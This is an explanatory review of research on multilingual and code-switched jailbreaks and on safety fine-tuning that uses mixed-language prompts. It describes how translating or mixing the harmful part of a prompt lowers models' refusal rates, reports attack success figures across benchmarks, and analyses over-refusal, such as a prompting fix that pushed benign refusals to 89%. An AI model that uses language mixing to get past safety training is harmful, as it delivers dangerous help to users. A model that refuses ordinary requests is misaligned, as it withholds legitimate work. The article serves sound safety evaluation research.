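# Code-switched safety fine-tuning and refusal in lower-resource languages

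## Code-switching, refusal training and the gap between languages

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can converse in dozens of languages. Developers train them to refuse harmful requests, such as those for help with fraud or weapons, but most of the examples used in this training are in English. A model that refuses a request in English may therefore comply when the same request is written in Bengali or Swahili, or in a mix of languages. One proposed remedy is code-switched safety fine-tuning, in which developers add mixed-language prompts, both harmful and benign, to the examples from which a model learns when to refuse.

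English dominates the research as well as the training data. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nearly 300 publications from computational-linguistics conferences and workshops between 2020 and 2024. For 2024, it counted 118 safety papers that dealt only with English and 35 that covered any other language. It also examined 24 leading models with published technical reports. Twenty of the models supported many languages, but only five of the reports described multilingual safety training and adversarial testing. *Safe at the Margins* (Lim, Khoo and colleagues, 2025), citing Meta's report, put the non-English share of Llama 3's fine-tuning data at 3%.

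### Code-switching

Code-switching means using two or more languages in one text or conversation. A speaker can switch within a sentence, as in "I left my 우산 at the office", where 우산 (*usan*) is Korean for "umbrella". A speaker can also switch between sentences, as in "I left my umbrella at the office. 내일 가져올게요." (The Korean sentence means "I'll bring it tomorrow.") Gupta, Jayarao and colleagues (2026) note in *Code-Mixing and Code-Switching for Text in the LLM Era* that "code-switching" technically refers to switching between sentences and "code-mixing" to switching within one, but that writers often use the terms interchangeably. Safety researchers mostly use "code-switching" for both.

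This is ordinary bilingual speech. People switch because they lack a word, because a technical term is easier to use in the other language, or because they want to include or exclude someone. Switching within a sentence also follows grammar. Linguists have proposed, for example, that switches occur where the word order of the two languages lines up, as in the umbrella sentence, where "my" comes before the noun in Korean too.

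Much of the code-switched text in safety research is less natural than a bilingual person's everyday mixture of two languages. Yoo, Yang and Lee (2024), in *Code-Switching Red-Teaming*, used a language model to blend translations of each harmful prompt into a single prompt. The prompts in the resulting test set, CSRT, mix up to ten languages, which hardly anyone does when talking. They are useful for stress-testing a model, but results on them do not automatically hold for everyday code-switching.

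### Training a model to refuse

A chat model is first pre-trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a huge body of text, which is how it acquires its languages. It learns to refuse later, from far smaller sets of examples. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, trace the problem to the mismatch between these stages, since a model can understand a request in Swahili without having been trained on any refusals in Swahili.

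The simplest way to teach refusal is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect prompts, pair each with the answer they want, and train the model to reproduce that answer. For a harmful prompt the answer is a refusal. If $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the wanted answer, and $\pi_\theta(y|x)$ the probability of that answer under the model, training minimises the cross-entropy loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y|x)\right],$$

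which is the negative log-probability of the wanted answer, averaged over the training pairs. The loss is zero when the model is certain to give the refusal, and it grows as the refusal becomes less likely. The harmful answer that the model might have given instead does not appear in the formula.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) brings that answer in. Each training example now holds a prompt and two answers, one preferred to the other; in safety training the preferred one is usually a refusal and the other complies with the harmful request. An older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, first trains a separate model to score answers and then trains the chat model to score well. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to express the score through the chat model's own probabilities, so that a single loss replaces both steps:

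$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta\,(r_w - r_l)\right)\right]$$

- $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the training examples.
- $x$ is the prompt.
- $y_w$ is the preferred answer, here the refusal.
- $y_l$ is the dispreferred answer, here the harmful one.
- $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training.
- $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, a fixed copy from before this stage, usually the one that SFT produced.
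- $r_w = \log\left(\pi_\theta(y_w|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)\right)$ is the logarithm of the refusal's probability under the model in training divided by its probability under the reference.
- $r_l$ is the same logarithm for the harmful answer $y_l$.
- $\beta$ is a positive number that controls how far the model may drift from the reference; a larger value holds it closer.
- $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

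At the start of training, the model and the reference are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the refusal and halves that of the harmful answer, the loss on that example falls to about 0.63 with $\beta = 0.1$. The loss depends only on the difference between the two logarithms. An example has more weight in each update when the model has shifted towards the wrong answer. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could cause the model to degenerate.

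DPO needs two answers to every prompt, which is a burden in a language with little data. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) needs one answer and a label, desirable or undesirable. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, took the idea from prospect theory, the psychological account of how people weigh gains and losses against a reference point. Their loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\lambda_y - v(x,y)\right], \qquad v(x,y) = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\,\sigma(\beta(r - z_0)) & \text{if } y \text{ is desirable} \\ \lambda_U\,\sigma(\beta(z_0 - r)) & \text{if } y \text{ is undesirable.} \end{cases}$$

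Here $r = \log\left(\pi_\theta(y|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\right)$ measures how much more likely the answer has become than it was under the reference model. The reference point $z_0$ estimates how far the model has drifted overall. The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ set how much desirable and undesirable examples count, and $\lambda_y$ is whichever applies. A desirable answer lowers the loss when its probability rises by more than the general drift, so a crude shift of the whole model lowers the loss only a little.

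Ethayarajh and colleagues reported that KTO matched or beat DPO on models of 1 to 30 billion parameters. On a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, KTO still outperformed DPO after they discarded up to 90% of the desirable examples. This is encouraging for languages with little data, but the comparison scored helpfulness, harmlessness and conciseness together and did not measure refusal separately.

All three methods can teach a model to refuse too much. If every training prompt is harmful, the model can lower its loss by refusing everything. Developers therefore include benign prompts with ordinary helpful answers. Lim and colleagues measured the effect on a model for Southeast Asian languages that they fine-tuned on Singlish, the English-based creole of Singapore. After SFT followed by KTO on harmful and benign prompts, the model refused 1.0% of benign test prompts. When they left the benign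 prompts out of the KTO stage, it refused 30.6%.

General questions about homework or cooking help with this, but matched benign prompts, which are worded like harmful ones, should help more. For example, "How do I kill the weeds in my garden?" shares its verb with requests a model should refuse, so a model that relies on vocabulary alone will wrongly refuse it.

### Attack success, refusal and over-refusal

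Three measures recur in this literature. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful prompts that receive an unsafe answer, so lower is safer. The refusal rate is the share of harmful prompts whose answer contains a refusal. The over-refusal rate, which some papers call the false positive rate, is the share of benign prompts that the model refuses. A model that refused everything would score perfectly on the first two measures but have an over-refusal rate of 100%.

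ASR and refusal rate need not add up to 100%. An answer that opens with an apology and then supplies the harmful details counts towards both. Yoo and colleagues found that 19.7% of the answers from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 contained both a refusal phrase and harmful content. An answer that misreads the prompt and rambles counts towards neither.

That second case matters most in lower-resource languages, because a model can appear safe when it simply hasn't understood the prompt. Deng and colleagues combined translated harmful prompts with a jailbreak, a role-play instruction people wrote to get around a model's refusals. With the instruction in English, ChatGPT gave unsafe answers 80.92% of the time on average. With the instruction translated into the language of the prompt, the average fell to 58.66%, with the largest drop in the low-resource languages. They guess that the model no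 longer fully understood the instruction. Yoo and colleagues score comprehension separately for this reason, and an ASR without such a score is hard to interpret.

Another language model usually scores the answers. Deng and colleagues translated each answer into English and had GPT-4 label it. In a preliminary check, GPT-4's labels agreed well with those of human annotators (a Cohen's kappa of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement).

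### MultiJail

Several studies on code-switching and refusal use the MultiJail test set or build on it. Deng and colleagues assembled it from 315 harmful English prompts, taking 15 from OpenAI's GPT-4 report and 300 from a collection of attacks that people had written for Anthropic. Native speakers translated the prompts into nine languages, and other native speakers checked a sample of the translations.

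The nine languages fall into three groups by their share of Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese are high-resource (above 1%), Arabic, Korean and Thai are medium-resource (0.1% to 1%), and Bengali, Swahili and Javanese are low-resource (below 0.1%). Other papers set the boundaries differently. Much of the later work uses Korean, which is medium-resource here.

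The first results, from 2023, gave these shares of unsafe answers to the plain prompts, without any jailbreak:

| Model | English | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 0.63% | 4.34% | 11.32% | 14.92% |
| GPT-4 | 0.95% | 3.60% | 4.13% | 10.16% |

Averages hide some of the variation between languages. ChatGPT gave an unsafe answer to 2 of the 315 prompts in English and to 89 of them in Bengali. The average unsafe rate was 11.15% with machine translation and 10.19% with human translation, so an attacker needed no language skills. These models are long out of date, and the figures are not a guide to current systems.

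MultiJail has two weaknesses that carry over to everything built on it. All its prompts were originally in English, so it is likely to miss insults, taboos and dangers specific to other cultures. Its main source has also been public since 2022. Yoo and colleagues suspected that Anthropic's Claude 3 did unusually well on prompts derived from MultiJail because the original prompts had been in its training data.

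### Where code-switched text enters

Code-switched text can be used at several stages of building and testing a chatbot, and a gain at one stage is weak evidence about the others.

Continued pre-training is further training to predict the next word in raw text, without instructions, refusals or preferences. Yoo, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Code-Switching Curriculum Learning for Multilingual Transfer in LLMs*, continued pre-training on mixed English and Korean text, followed by text in each language alone. Such training doesn't teach new refusals, so if a model refuses more harmful prompts afterwards, a plausible explanation is that the training tied the two languages more closely together, making its existing refusals apply to more prompts.

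In safety fine-tuning, by contrast, developers train the model on mixed-language prompts paired with the answers they want. The Singlish study by Lim and colleagues is an example. They took their texts from Singaporean online forums and regard such writing as code-mixed, but Singlish is a creole with its own settled grammar, and its speakers are not always alternating between languages.

Developers can also train a moderation classifier, a separate model that labels prompts or answers as harmful so that the chatbot's operator can block them. Training on code-switched examples may improve the classifier without changing the chat model. Users of the finished product might not notice that only the classifier had improved, but anyone running the chat model without the classifier would.

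Finally, the mixed text may appear only in the test, as in CSRT. Such a test can reveal a weakness, but it would take a training experiment to find out whether training on similar text would repair it.

### Three claims of success

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on harmful and benign prompts that mix English and Korean, and the attack success rate falls. That result could support a narrow claim or a much broader one.

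The narrowest claim is that the model does better on new prompts in the same mixture. Lim and colleagues tested this with 25,000 Singlish prompts held out from training. The MultiJail paper by Deng and colleagues describes a fine-tuning experiment of similar scope, although it used translated prompts without code-switching. They fine-tuned ChatGPT on 500 examples in ten languages, and its average unsafe rate outside English fell from 10.19% to 3.95%. The test used the same ten languages, so the result doesn't show how the model would do in others.

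A broader claim is about transfer to held-out languages, which are absent from the safety training data but present in the test. This claim is the one that matters for most of the world's languages, since no developer will write refusals in all of them. It needs direct testing, because Yong and colleagues cite several studies in which training against toxic or biased output carried over to other languages, but also several in which refusal training did not. Even when a language is held out of the safety data, the pre-training data may include plenty of it, and transfer is easier to a language the model already handles well than to one it handles poorly.

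The remaining claim is about held-out harms, meaning requests or whole categories of request that the safety training never covered. A model trained to refuse fraud and drug requests in mixed English and Korean may or may not refuse a request about weapons in the same mixture. A translated test set can mislead here, because if the training data contain a harmful prompt in English, testing the same prompt in Swahili changes only the language. The hardest test uses an unfamiliar harm in an unfamiliar language, and it is the closest to the conditions a deployed model will encounter.

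## Tests of existing models with code-switched harmful prompts

Many existing models refuse harmful prompts less often when the prompts mix languages, which is a reason to train on code-switched text. CSRT is the best-known test of this weakness. Researchers have since tested two-language mixtures, speech and newer models, and most have found the same weakness. The size of the drop in refusals varies a great deal, partly because studies differ in how they treat answers to prompts that the model did not understand.

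### CSRT

Yoo and colleagues built CSRT from the 315 MultiJail prompts, using OpenAI's GPT-4o to write the code-switched versions. A CSRT prompt contains 7.8 languages on average. About a fifth of the tokens are English, and each of the other languages accounts for 7.5% to 10.4%.

They tested ten models from 2024: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, and seven open models from the Llama 3, Qwen 1.5 and Mistral families. For comparison, they also ran the original MultiJail prompts in four languages, one language at a time. GPT-4o scored the answers. The table gives percentage attack success rates for the six models with a full set of published results. The last row gives simple means.

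| Model | English | Korean | Javanese | Mixed (CSRT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 15.4 | 16.6 | 19.0 | 29.5 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 19.4 | 21.0 | 26.0 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 1.3 | 13.4 | 8.9 | 3.2 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 16.3 | 22.5 | 28.6 | 33.6 |
| Qwen 1.5 (7B) | 20.5 | 30.2 | 41.1 | 46.7 |
| Mistral (7B) | 18.1 | 27.4 | 37.2 | 43.2 |
| Average | 14.2 | 21.6 | 26.0 | 30.4 |

Five of the six models gave more harmful answers to the mixed prompts than to prompts in any single language.

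Yoo and colleagues report in the abstract that code-switched prompts produce 46.7% more successful attacks than English prompts, and they kept that figure in the 2025 conference version. It is hard to reconcile with the table, where the average attack success rate slightly more than doubles, from 14.2% to 30.4%, a rise of 16 percentage points. The other four models, whose results appear only in a graph, could shift the average. But 46.7% is also Qwen 1.5's attack success rate on the code-switched prompts, so the abstract's figure may be a slip, and the table is the better guide.

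Mixing languages accounts for only part of the rise. Prompts entirely in Javanese raise the average from 14.2% to 26.0%, and mixed prompts add another 4.4 points. For GPT-4o, the difference between Javanese and mixed prompts is 5 points, but with 315 prompts, chance alone can move either rate by about 5 points in either direction. The difference goes in the same direction in five of the six models, which is better evidence than the difference in any one model.

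Claude 3 Sonnet is the exception, giving harmful answers to 13.4% of the Korean prompts but only 3.2% of the mixed ones. Claude 3 Opus behaved similarly (7.8% and 3.2%). If Anthropic had used the seed prompts in training, as Yoo and colleagues suspect, that would explain the very low English rate. It would explain less well why the mixed prompts drew fewer harmful answers than the Korean ones, unless the model could recognise the originals from the English words that remained. Whatever the reason, these results are weak evidence of how Claude would handle new mixed-language prompts.

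The effect also differed between kinds of harm. Code-switching raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's attack success rate most, in relative terms, where the model had been safest in English. The rate rose from 2.0% to 17.1% on prompts about bias and from zero to 7.6% on hate speech, compared with a rise from 24% to 30% on non-violent crime.

GPT-4o wrote the mixed prompts, scored the answers and was one of the models tested, which is not ideal. As a check, one author labelled 120 answers by hand. The reported correlation with GPT-4o's labels was 90.4% for harm, 86.1% for refusal and 92.5% for comprehension.

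A second version of the test used machine translations instead of human ones. The average attack success rate for the same six models fell by about 4 points to 26.2%, and most models understood the prompts better. Yoo and colleagues suppose that the human translators had kept slang and indirect wording, while the machine translations used plainer terms for the harm. If so, developers who build training data with machine translation, the cheapest method, will train on the easier prompts.

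### How many languages, and which

To find out what drives the effect, Yoo and colleagues varied the languages in each mixture. They produced a version of each seed prompt for every combination of two, four, six, eight or ten languages, which makes 511 versions per prompt and about 161,000 in total. They tested these on GPT-4o and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. Attack success rose with the number of languages and was highest with all ten. Two-language mixtures, which are closest to how bilingual people write, still drew more harmful answers than single-language prompts, but they reported the results only as curves, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

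The average at each step includes every combination of languages, so no language is over-represented and the rise can't come from adding the hardest languages last. But a prompt with more languages also switches more often and breaks up more phrases, and the experiment does not separate the effect of this choppiness from the effect of the number of languages.

A further comparison used six languages in every mixture but varied which six. English counted as 0, each high-resource language as 1, each medium-resource language as 2 and each low-resource language as 3, and the totals ranged from 7 to 15. Attack success rose with the total. This comparison is confounded, because a mixture must include English to score 7 and exclude it to score 15. The higher attack success might therefore be due as much to the absence of English as to the presence of Javanese or Swahili.

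Ten-language mixtures are not bilingual speech, so neither experiment shows how often a Korean–English bilingual will get an unsafe answer by accident.

### When a confused answer counts as safe

In CSRT, an answer can be scored as both harmful and a refusal. GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 13.7% of the English prompts, yet 99.2% of its English answers contained a refusal, so at most 0.8% can have been harmful without one. In the mixed condition only 54.2% of answers contained a refusal, so many more of the harmful ones may have been plain compliance. The overlap may also explain why Yoo and colleagues report a harm rate of 15.4% for GPT-3.5 Turbo in English when Deng and colleagues had found 0.63% for an earlier version on the same prompts. If one judge marks a refusal followed by some harmful detail as unsafe and another marks it as safe, their harm rates will differ widely. Harm rates are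 therefore safer to compare within a study than between studies.

The comprehension score measures whether the answer is a relevant response to the prompt. An answer fails if it is random, misreads the request, or only repeats the prompt or comments on its languages. GPT-3.5 Turbo, for instance, responded to one code-switched prompt by translating a phrase from it into several languages. That answer is harmless but isn't a refusal, and a model that understood the prompt better might have complied.

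The last two columns of this table show the attack success rate divided by the comprehension score, which is a rough estimate of how often a model complied when it understood the prompt. The estimate assumes that the model understood every prompt that it answered harmfully. This seems reasonable, but Yoo and colleagues do not report it.

| Model | Understood, Javanese (%) | Understood, mixed (%) | Harmful per 100 understood, Javanese | Harmful per 100 understood, mixed |
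|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.9 | 65.4 | 28 | 45 |
| GPT-4o | 59.3 | 67.2 | 35 | 39 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 61.8 | 80.3 | 14 | 4 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 54.9 | 78.1 | 52 | 43 |
| Qwen 1.5 (7B) | 68.3 | 85.1 | 60 | 55 |
| Mistral (7B) | 66.8 | 70.2 | 56 | 62 |

Measured by harmful answers per understood prompt, mixed prompts no longer look uniformly worse than Javanese ones. Llama 3 and Qwen 1.5 gave more harmful answers to the mixed prompts overall, but they also understood many more of them, and their rate per understood prompt was slightly lower. Mixed prompts still look worse than English ones, for which GPT-4o's figure is only 15. These numbers are rough, partly because the comprehension score counts a bare refusal as understanding, so a model that refused every prompt it couldn't read would get a perfect comprehension score.

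Mixed text is harder for models even when it is harmless. On 300 general-knowledge questions, GPT-4o's comprehension score fell from 98.9% in English to 83.2% in a ten-language mixture. Newer models also score lower on more natural mixtures. In *Indi-RomCoM* (2026), a test of everyday instructions that mix English with Indian languages in Latin script, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 68.7% in English and 61.2% at the heaviest level of mixing.

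Cohere Labs' *Mix, Fine-Tune, Break* describes how a group of volunteers tested Tiny Aya, a multilingual model, in 2026 on harmful prompts that mixed English with Hindi or Romanian. The model refused 66% of the prompts. On about 30% it gave what the volunteers call "confused" answers: it replied in the wrong language, treated the prompt as a translation exercise or produced something incoherent. A benchmark that sorts answers only into safe and unsafe would have counted these answers as safe, giving the model a safety rate of 96%.

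Excluding the confused answers, Tiny Aya refused about 94% of the remaining prompts, so those figures can also support a more favorable reading. The volunteers do not claim that confused answers are unsafe. They argue that as models get better at reading mixed text, these answers will become either refusals or harmful replies, and nobody can yet say which. The post covers one model and gives no sample sizes, so the exact shares matter less than the existence of confused answers as a category. When the team fine-tuned the model on harmful English data, the confused share rose to about 44–45%.

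The opposite error is to count a model's confused responses as harmful. In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) tested three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters in 18 languages, from Spanish to Guaraní. Each of their code-switched prompts is in English except for the stretch of words that distinguishes it from a matched benign prompt. They report attack success rates of 82% for Llama 3.1 and 62% for Aya Expanse, another multilingual model from Cohere, when that stretch was in Yoruba. Prompts entirely in Yoruba had a 100% success rate against Llama 3.1.

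These success rates are high, but they count any answer that a classifier did not label a refusal. Ifebi and colleagues discarded answers that were very short, garbled or in an unexpected language, but a fluent answer to the wrong question would still have counted. In CSRT, the slightly older Llama 3 of the same size understood only 55% of the Javanese prompts, and Minionese places Javanese and Yoruba in the same lowest resource tier. Llama 3.1 is therefore unlikely to have understood and complied with every Yoruba prompt. The results are good evidence that refusals disappear in these languages, but only weak evidence of how much harmful help the models give instead.

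Minionese adds a comparison that CSRT lacks. On Llama 3.1, the success rate of full translation rose from about 8% in high-resource languages to more than 70% in the two lowest tiers. The success rate of code-switching was moderate to high in all tiers and rose much less steeply across them. Because most of each code-switched prompt is in English, a model is probably more likely to understand it than a full translation, so comprehension problems should distort the code-switching rates less.

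### Two languages at a time

*Attributional Safety Failures in Large Language Models under Code-Mixed Perturbations* (Banerjee, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) tested small versions of Phi, Llama 3.1 and Mistral on prompts closer to real bilingual writing, with GPT-4o as the judge. Each prompt follows the grammar of one of ten languages, including Korean, Hindi and German, and about 40% of its content is English.

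On prompts about widely recognised harms, such as extremism and violence, the average attack success rate rose from 9.2% to 67.6% for Phi, from 27.8% to 49.1% for Llama and from 18.2% to 72.1% for Mistral. These effects are far larger than CSRT's, even though the mixtures were much milder. The ranking of languages also differs. Phi was most vulnerable to the German mixture (84.3%) and least vulnerable to the Korean one (50.0%), although German has far more training text and is much closer to English. This does not fit the idea that mixing is dangerous mainly because it brings in lower-resource languages.

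The size of the effect is hard to judge. The mixed prompts are compared with English ones, but a prompt that is 60% Korean is both mixed and mostly Korean, and without a fully Korean version it is impossible to tell which matters. The attack success rate is also reported without a comprehension score. For a second set of prompts, about harms specific to one culture, such as caste discrimination, the main problem was recognising the harm at all. Llama and Mistral already gave harmful answers to these prompts about 75% of the time before any mixing, and mixing raised that to about 84%.

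Ceccatelli, Jeon and Adelani (2026) used matched benign prompts in *SpeechJBB* to help distinguish misunderstanding from unsafe compliance. They took 100 harmful prompts and 100 benign counterparts from an existing English benchmark, translated them into German, Spanish, French and Italian, and made spoken versions in each language and in each pair of languages. Native speakers checked the results. Nine models that accept speech then answered the prompts, and a judge classified each answer as a refusal, a harmful reply or a "deflection", meaning an irrelevant answer that neither refuses nor helps. They took the "deflection" label from *TukaBench* (2026), a jailbreak benchmark for African languages that also has a code-switched condition.

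The averages over the nine models were as follows.

| Prompt | Refusal | Deflection | Harmful reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| One language | 81.5% | 2.0% | 16.4% |
| English and another language | 79.3% | 3.7% | 17.0% |
| Two languages other than English | 69.8% | 9.3% | 20.9% |

Very little changed when the mixture included English, but refusals fell by nearly 12 points when it didn't. Deflections rose by more than 7 points and harmful replies by about 4.5, so counting only refusals could overstate the loss of safety.

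On the benign prompts, the share of helpful answers fell from 70.9% for prompts in one language to 55.7% for mixtures without English, and deflections rose from 4.6% to 16.7%, so the models clearly understood less. On the harmful prompts, however, eight of the nine models gave more harmful replies. Poorer understanding should have reduced harmful replies, since a model can hardly fulfil a request it hasn't understood, so some of the lost refusals must have another cause. This is the best evidence so far that code-switching weakens refusal of prompts that models do understand.

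The 4.5-point rise is not conclusive evidence of an effect from code-switching. The one-language average includes English, usually the safest language, while the worst-scoring mixtures contain none, so part of the rise may come from the absence of English. The judge was also least reliable on mixtures without English, where it agreed with human annotators on 76.7% of answers, against 85% overall. Most of the disagreements were about whether an answer was a deflection or a harmful reply, and the rise depends on that distinction. All five languages are European and well resourced.

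The differences between models are larger than any effect of mixing. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave harmful replies to 2.7% of the one-language prompts and 7.9% of the mixtures without English. For Voxtral, an open model from the French company Mistral, the figures were 46.8% and 49.8%. Voxtral answered 68.5% of the benign prompts in those mixtures correctly, so confusion does not explain its harmful replies. Its refusal training is weak, and fixing its behaviour on code-switched prompts alone would still leave it giving harmful replies to nearly half of the one-language prompts.

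Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, asked which part of a prompt has to change language. They split each harmful prompt into the request (such as "write a script") and the harmful content, and put each part into English, Chinese or Spanish independently. The rest of the sentence stayed in English. After several checks, 190 of the 300 prompts they had sampled remained usable in all nine versions. They ran them on four models, all more recent than those in CSRT. These are the shares of unsafe answers when only the harmful content was in another language:

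| Model | All English | Spanish content | Chinese content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.2% | 9.6% | 9.1% |
| DeepSeek | 2.1% | 10.0% | 3.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.0% | 0.5% | 1.1% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 11.1% | 22.6% | 19.5% |

Three of the four models were vulnerable even with two of the world's best-resourced languages. The fourth, GPT-5.4-mini, refused at least 97% of the harmful prompts in every version, so the weakness isn't inevitable in language models. GPT-5.4-mini may also refuse too many harmless prompts, but the study included only 50 usable benign prompts, too few to settle that.

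Translating the request instead of the harmful content usually had less effect. With a Spanish request and English content, Gemini's unsafe rate was 3.7% and Mistral's 11.6%, close to their rates in English. The contrast is tentative because none of the differences in refusal rate that Zhou and colleagues had planned to test, on Gemini and DeepSeek, remained significant after they corrected for multiple tests. A 13.7-point difference for Spanish on Mistral remained significant, but they added that model later as an exploratory step. The harmful content is also longer than the request, so translating it puts more foreign text into the prompt.

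Zhou and colleagues chose refusal as their main measure because judge models agree on it. In a pilot study, two judges agreed on whether an answer was a refusal 97.9% of the time, but switching from one to the other raised Gemini's unsafe rate from 6.4% to 17.4%, a bigger change than many of the effects in this literature. In the main study, the two judges were much closer on unsafe answers, and each matched human labels on about 96% of a sample of 185 answers. Zhou and colleagues warn against treating a lower refusal rate as harm. They also checked comprehension by asking Gemini to recover both parts of each prompt, which it did for 70.4% of them. Differences in refusal were roughly the same size when the comparison was restricted to those prompts.

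Zhou and colleagues also describe an earlier test, *Multilingual Blending* by Song, Huang and colleagues (2025), which mixed languages in both the question and the answer. The test used 55 languages, and its results varied between language groups.

Script adds a complication, because people who mix Hindi or Urdu with English often type everything in Latin letters. *Code-Switching as a Safety Failure Mode in Large Language Models* (Jamil and Rafi, 2026) tested seven models on prompts in English, mixed Urdu and English, and fully romanised Urdu. The prompts covered threats, coercion, psychological distress and passive suicidal ideation. The models recognised danger less reliably in the mixed and romanised versions than in English, and failed worst on suicidal ideation. Instruction-tuned and reasoning models held up better. When someone hints at suicide, the model needs to notice and respond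 with care, and a refusal could be the wrong response. Refusal rates and attack success rates would not measure whether it does so.

Studies disagree on whether romanisation by itself weakens safety. *Minionese*, by Ifebi and colleagues, reports a 99% success rate against Llama 3.1 for Hindi in Latin letters. *IndicJR* (2026), which covers 12 South Asian languages and 12 models, found that jailbreaks succeeded less often in Latin letters than in the native script, by an average of 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1. The two studies use different prompts and score answers differently. *Minionese* counts any fluent non-refusal as a success, so some of the disagreement may come from models misunderstanding the prompt. A test of romanised Hindi mixed with English measures the effects of script and code-switching together, so a developer would need to test the script separately to know which one needs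 attention.

### What a gap implies for training

Ceccatelli and colleagues also tried a remedy that needs no training. They instructed each model to restate unclear speech in English and check what the speaker wanted before answering. Voxtral and GPT-4o mostly became more reluctant to answer anything. Voxtral's harmful replies fell from 48.3% to 21.8%, but its refusals of benign prompts rose from 7.2% to 69.0%. GPT-4o's harmful replies fell only from 11.1% to 9.7%, while its refusals of benign prompts rose from 10.8% to 89.3%. Ceccatelli and colleagues suggest safety fine-tuning on code-switched speech as a next step, but did not try it.

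Training on mixed-language prompts could fail in the same way, and CSRT alone would not reveal this failure, because all of its safety prompts are harmful. A developer who trained on CSRT would also need different prompts to test the model.

The size of a gap also doesn't indicate which kind of training to use. If a model understands a mixed-language prompt and complies anyway, the obvious thing to try is training it on examples of refusals in mixed languages. If it doesn't understand the prompt, it may first need more training on mixed-language text, which could make it more dangerous before it becomes safer. Only a test after training can show whether confused answers, like 30% of Tiny Aya's, turn into refusals or compliance.

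## Continued pre-training on code-switched text and the Korean result

Yoo and colleagues tested whether extra training on mixed-language text changes how often a model refuses harmful prompts. They continued the pre-training of Qwen 2, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on text that mixed Korean and English, and ran the test on a small version of it. Their method, code-switching curriculum learning (CSCL), uses no harmful prompts or refusals in training, so it is not safety fine-tuning.

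### The three stages

CSCL imitates how people learn a second language. Beginners mix in words from the language they already speak, and with practice they produce whole sentences and finally become fluent. In machine learning, curriculum learning means training on examples in order from easy to hard.

In the first stage, the model reads sentences that mix the two languages. Yoo and colleagues gave GPT-4o pairs of Korean and English sentences with the same meaning and asked it to combine each pair into one mixed sentence. One result was "오늘 talk에서는 a different idea를 말씀드리려고 합니다" ("In today's talk I'd like to present a different idea"), which uses Korean grammar with English nouns. The sentences switch language 5.3 times on average, in stretches of about four Korean words and two English ones. GPT-4o sometimes repeated itself across languages, which bilingual people rarely do. For example,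 it wrote "after becoming an adult" in Korean and then "adult earnings" in English.

In the second stage, Korean and English alternate by sentence, and the English sentences continue the passage rather than translate the Korean. The third stage uses ordinary single-language text, half Korean and half English. The English half is meant to limit how much English the model forgets.

Each stage has one billion tokens, and training made three passes through the data. According to the *Qwen2 Technical Report* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), Alibaba had already trained the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2 on 7 trillion tokens, so the three billion tokens of CSCL add only about 0.04% to its training data.

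### Gains in Korean

Yoo and colleagues compared CSCL with ordinary continued pre-training, which uses Korean and English text without mixing them. On K-MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in Korean, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2 scored 46.5% at the start, 49.8% after ordinary training and 54.1% after CSCL. The model's score on MMLU, a similar test in English, fell from 70.3% to 66.7% after ordinary training and to 67.0% after CSCL.

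Most of the gain seems to come from mixing the languages, and little from the order of the training stages. When Yoo and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model on the same material in random order, it scored 38.5% on K-MMLU, against 39.1% with the curriculum. Training on either kind of mixed text alone also beat training on single-language text.

The quality of the mixed sentences hardly mattered either. Yoo and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with a one-billion-parameter Llama model, and then with a simple program that swapped random Korean nouns for English ones from a dictionary. On the Korean part of Multilingual MMLU, a translated version of MMLU, the small Qwen 2 scored 49.4% with GPT-4o's sentences and 49.3% with either substitute, compared with 38.9% after ordinary training. This is encouraging for languages that no current model writes well. Which language supplied the grammar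 mattered more. When GPT-4o put Korean words into English sentences, instead of English words into Korean ones, the score fell to 43.6%.

Some of the benefit may come from translation rather than mixing. GPT-4o wrote the mixed sentences from translated pairs, so they also carry information about which Korean and English expressions correspond. *A Two-Way Street* (2026), a survey of research on mixed-language text and speech, describes an experiment by Shao and colleagues that removed bilingual documents from pre-training data. Translation scores fell by 56%, but the loss came from the missing parallel text (the same content in both languages) rather than the missing code-switched text. The natural check would have been to train a model on the same Korean and English sentence pairs side by side, without mixing, but Yoo and colleagues did not do this. The dictionary result counts somewhat against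 the translation explanation, because swapping a few nouns never shows the model a full translation.

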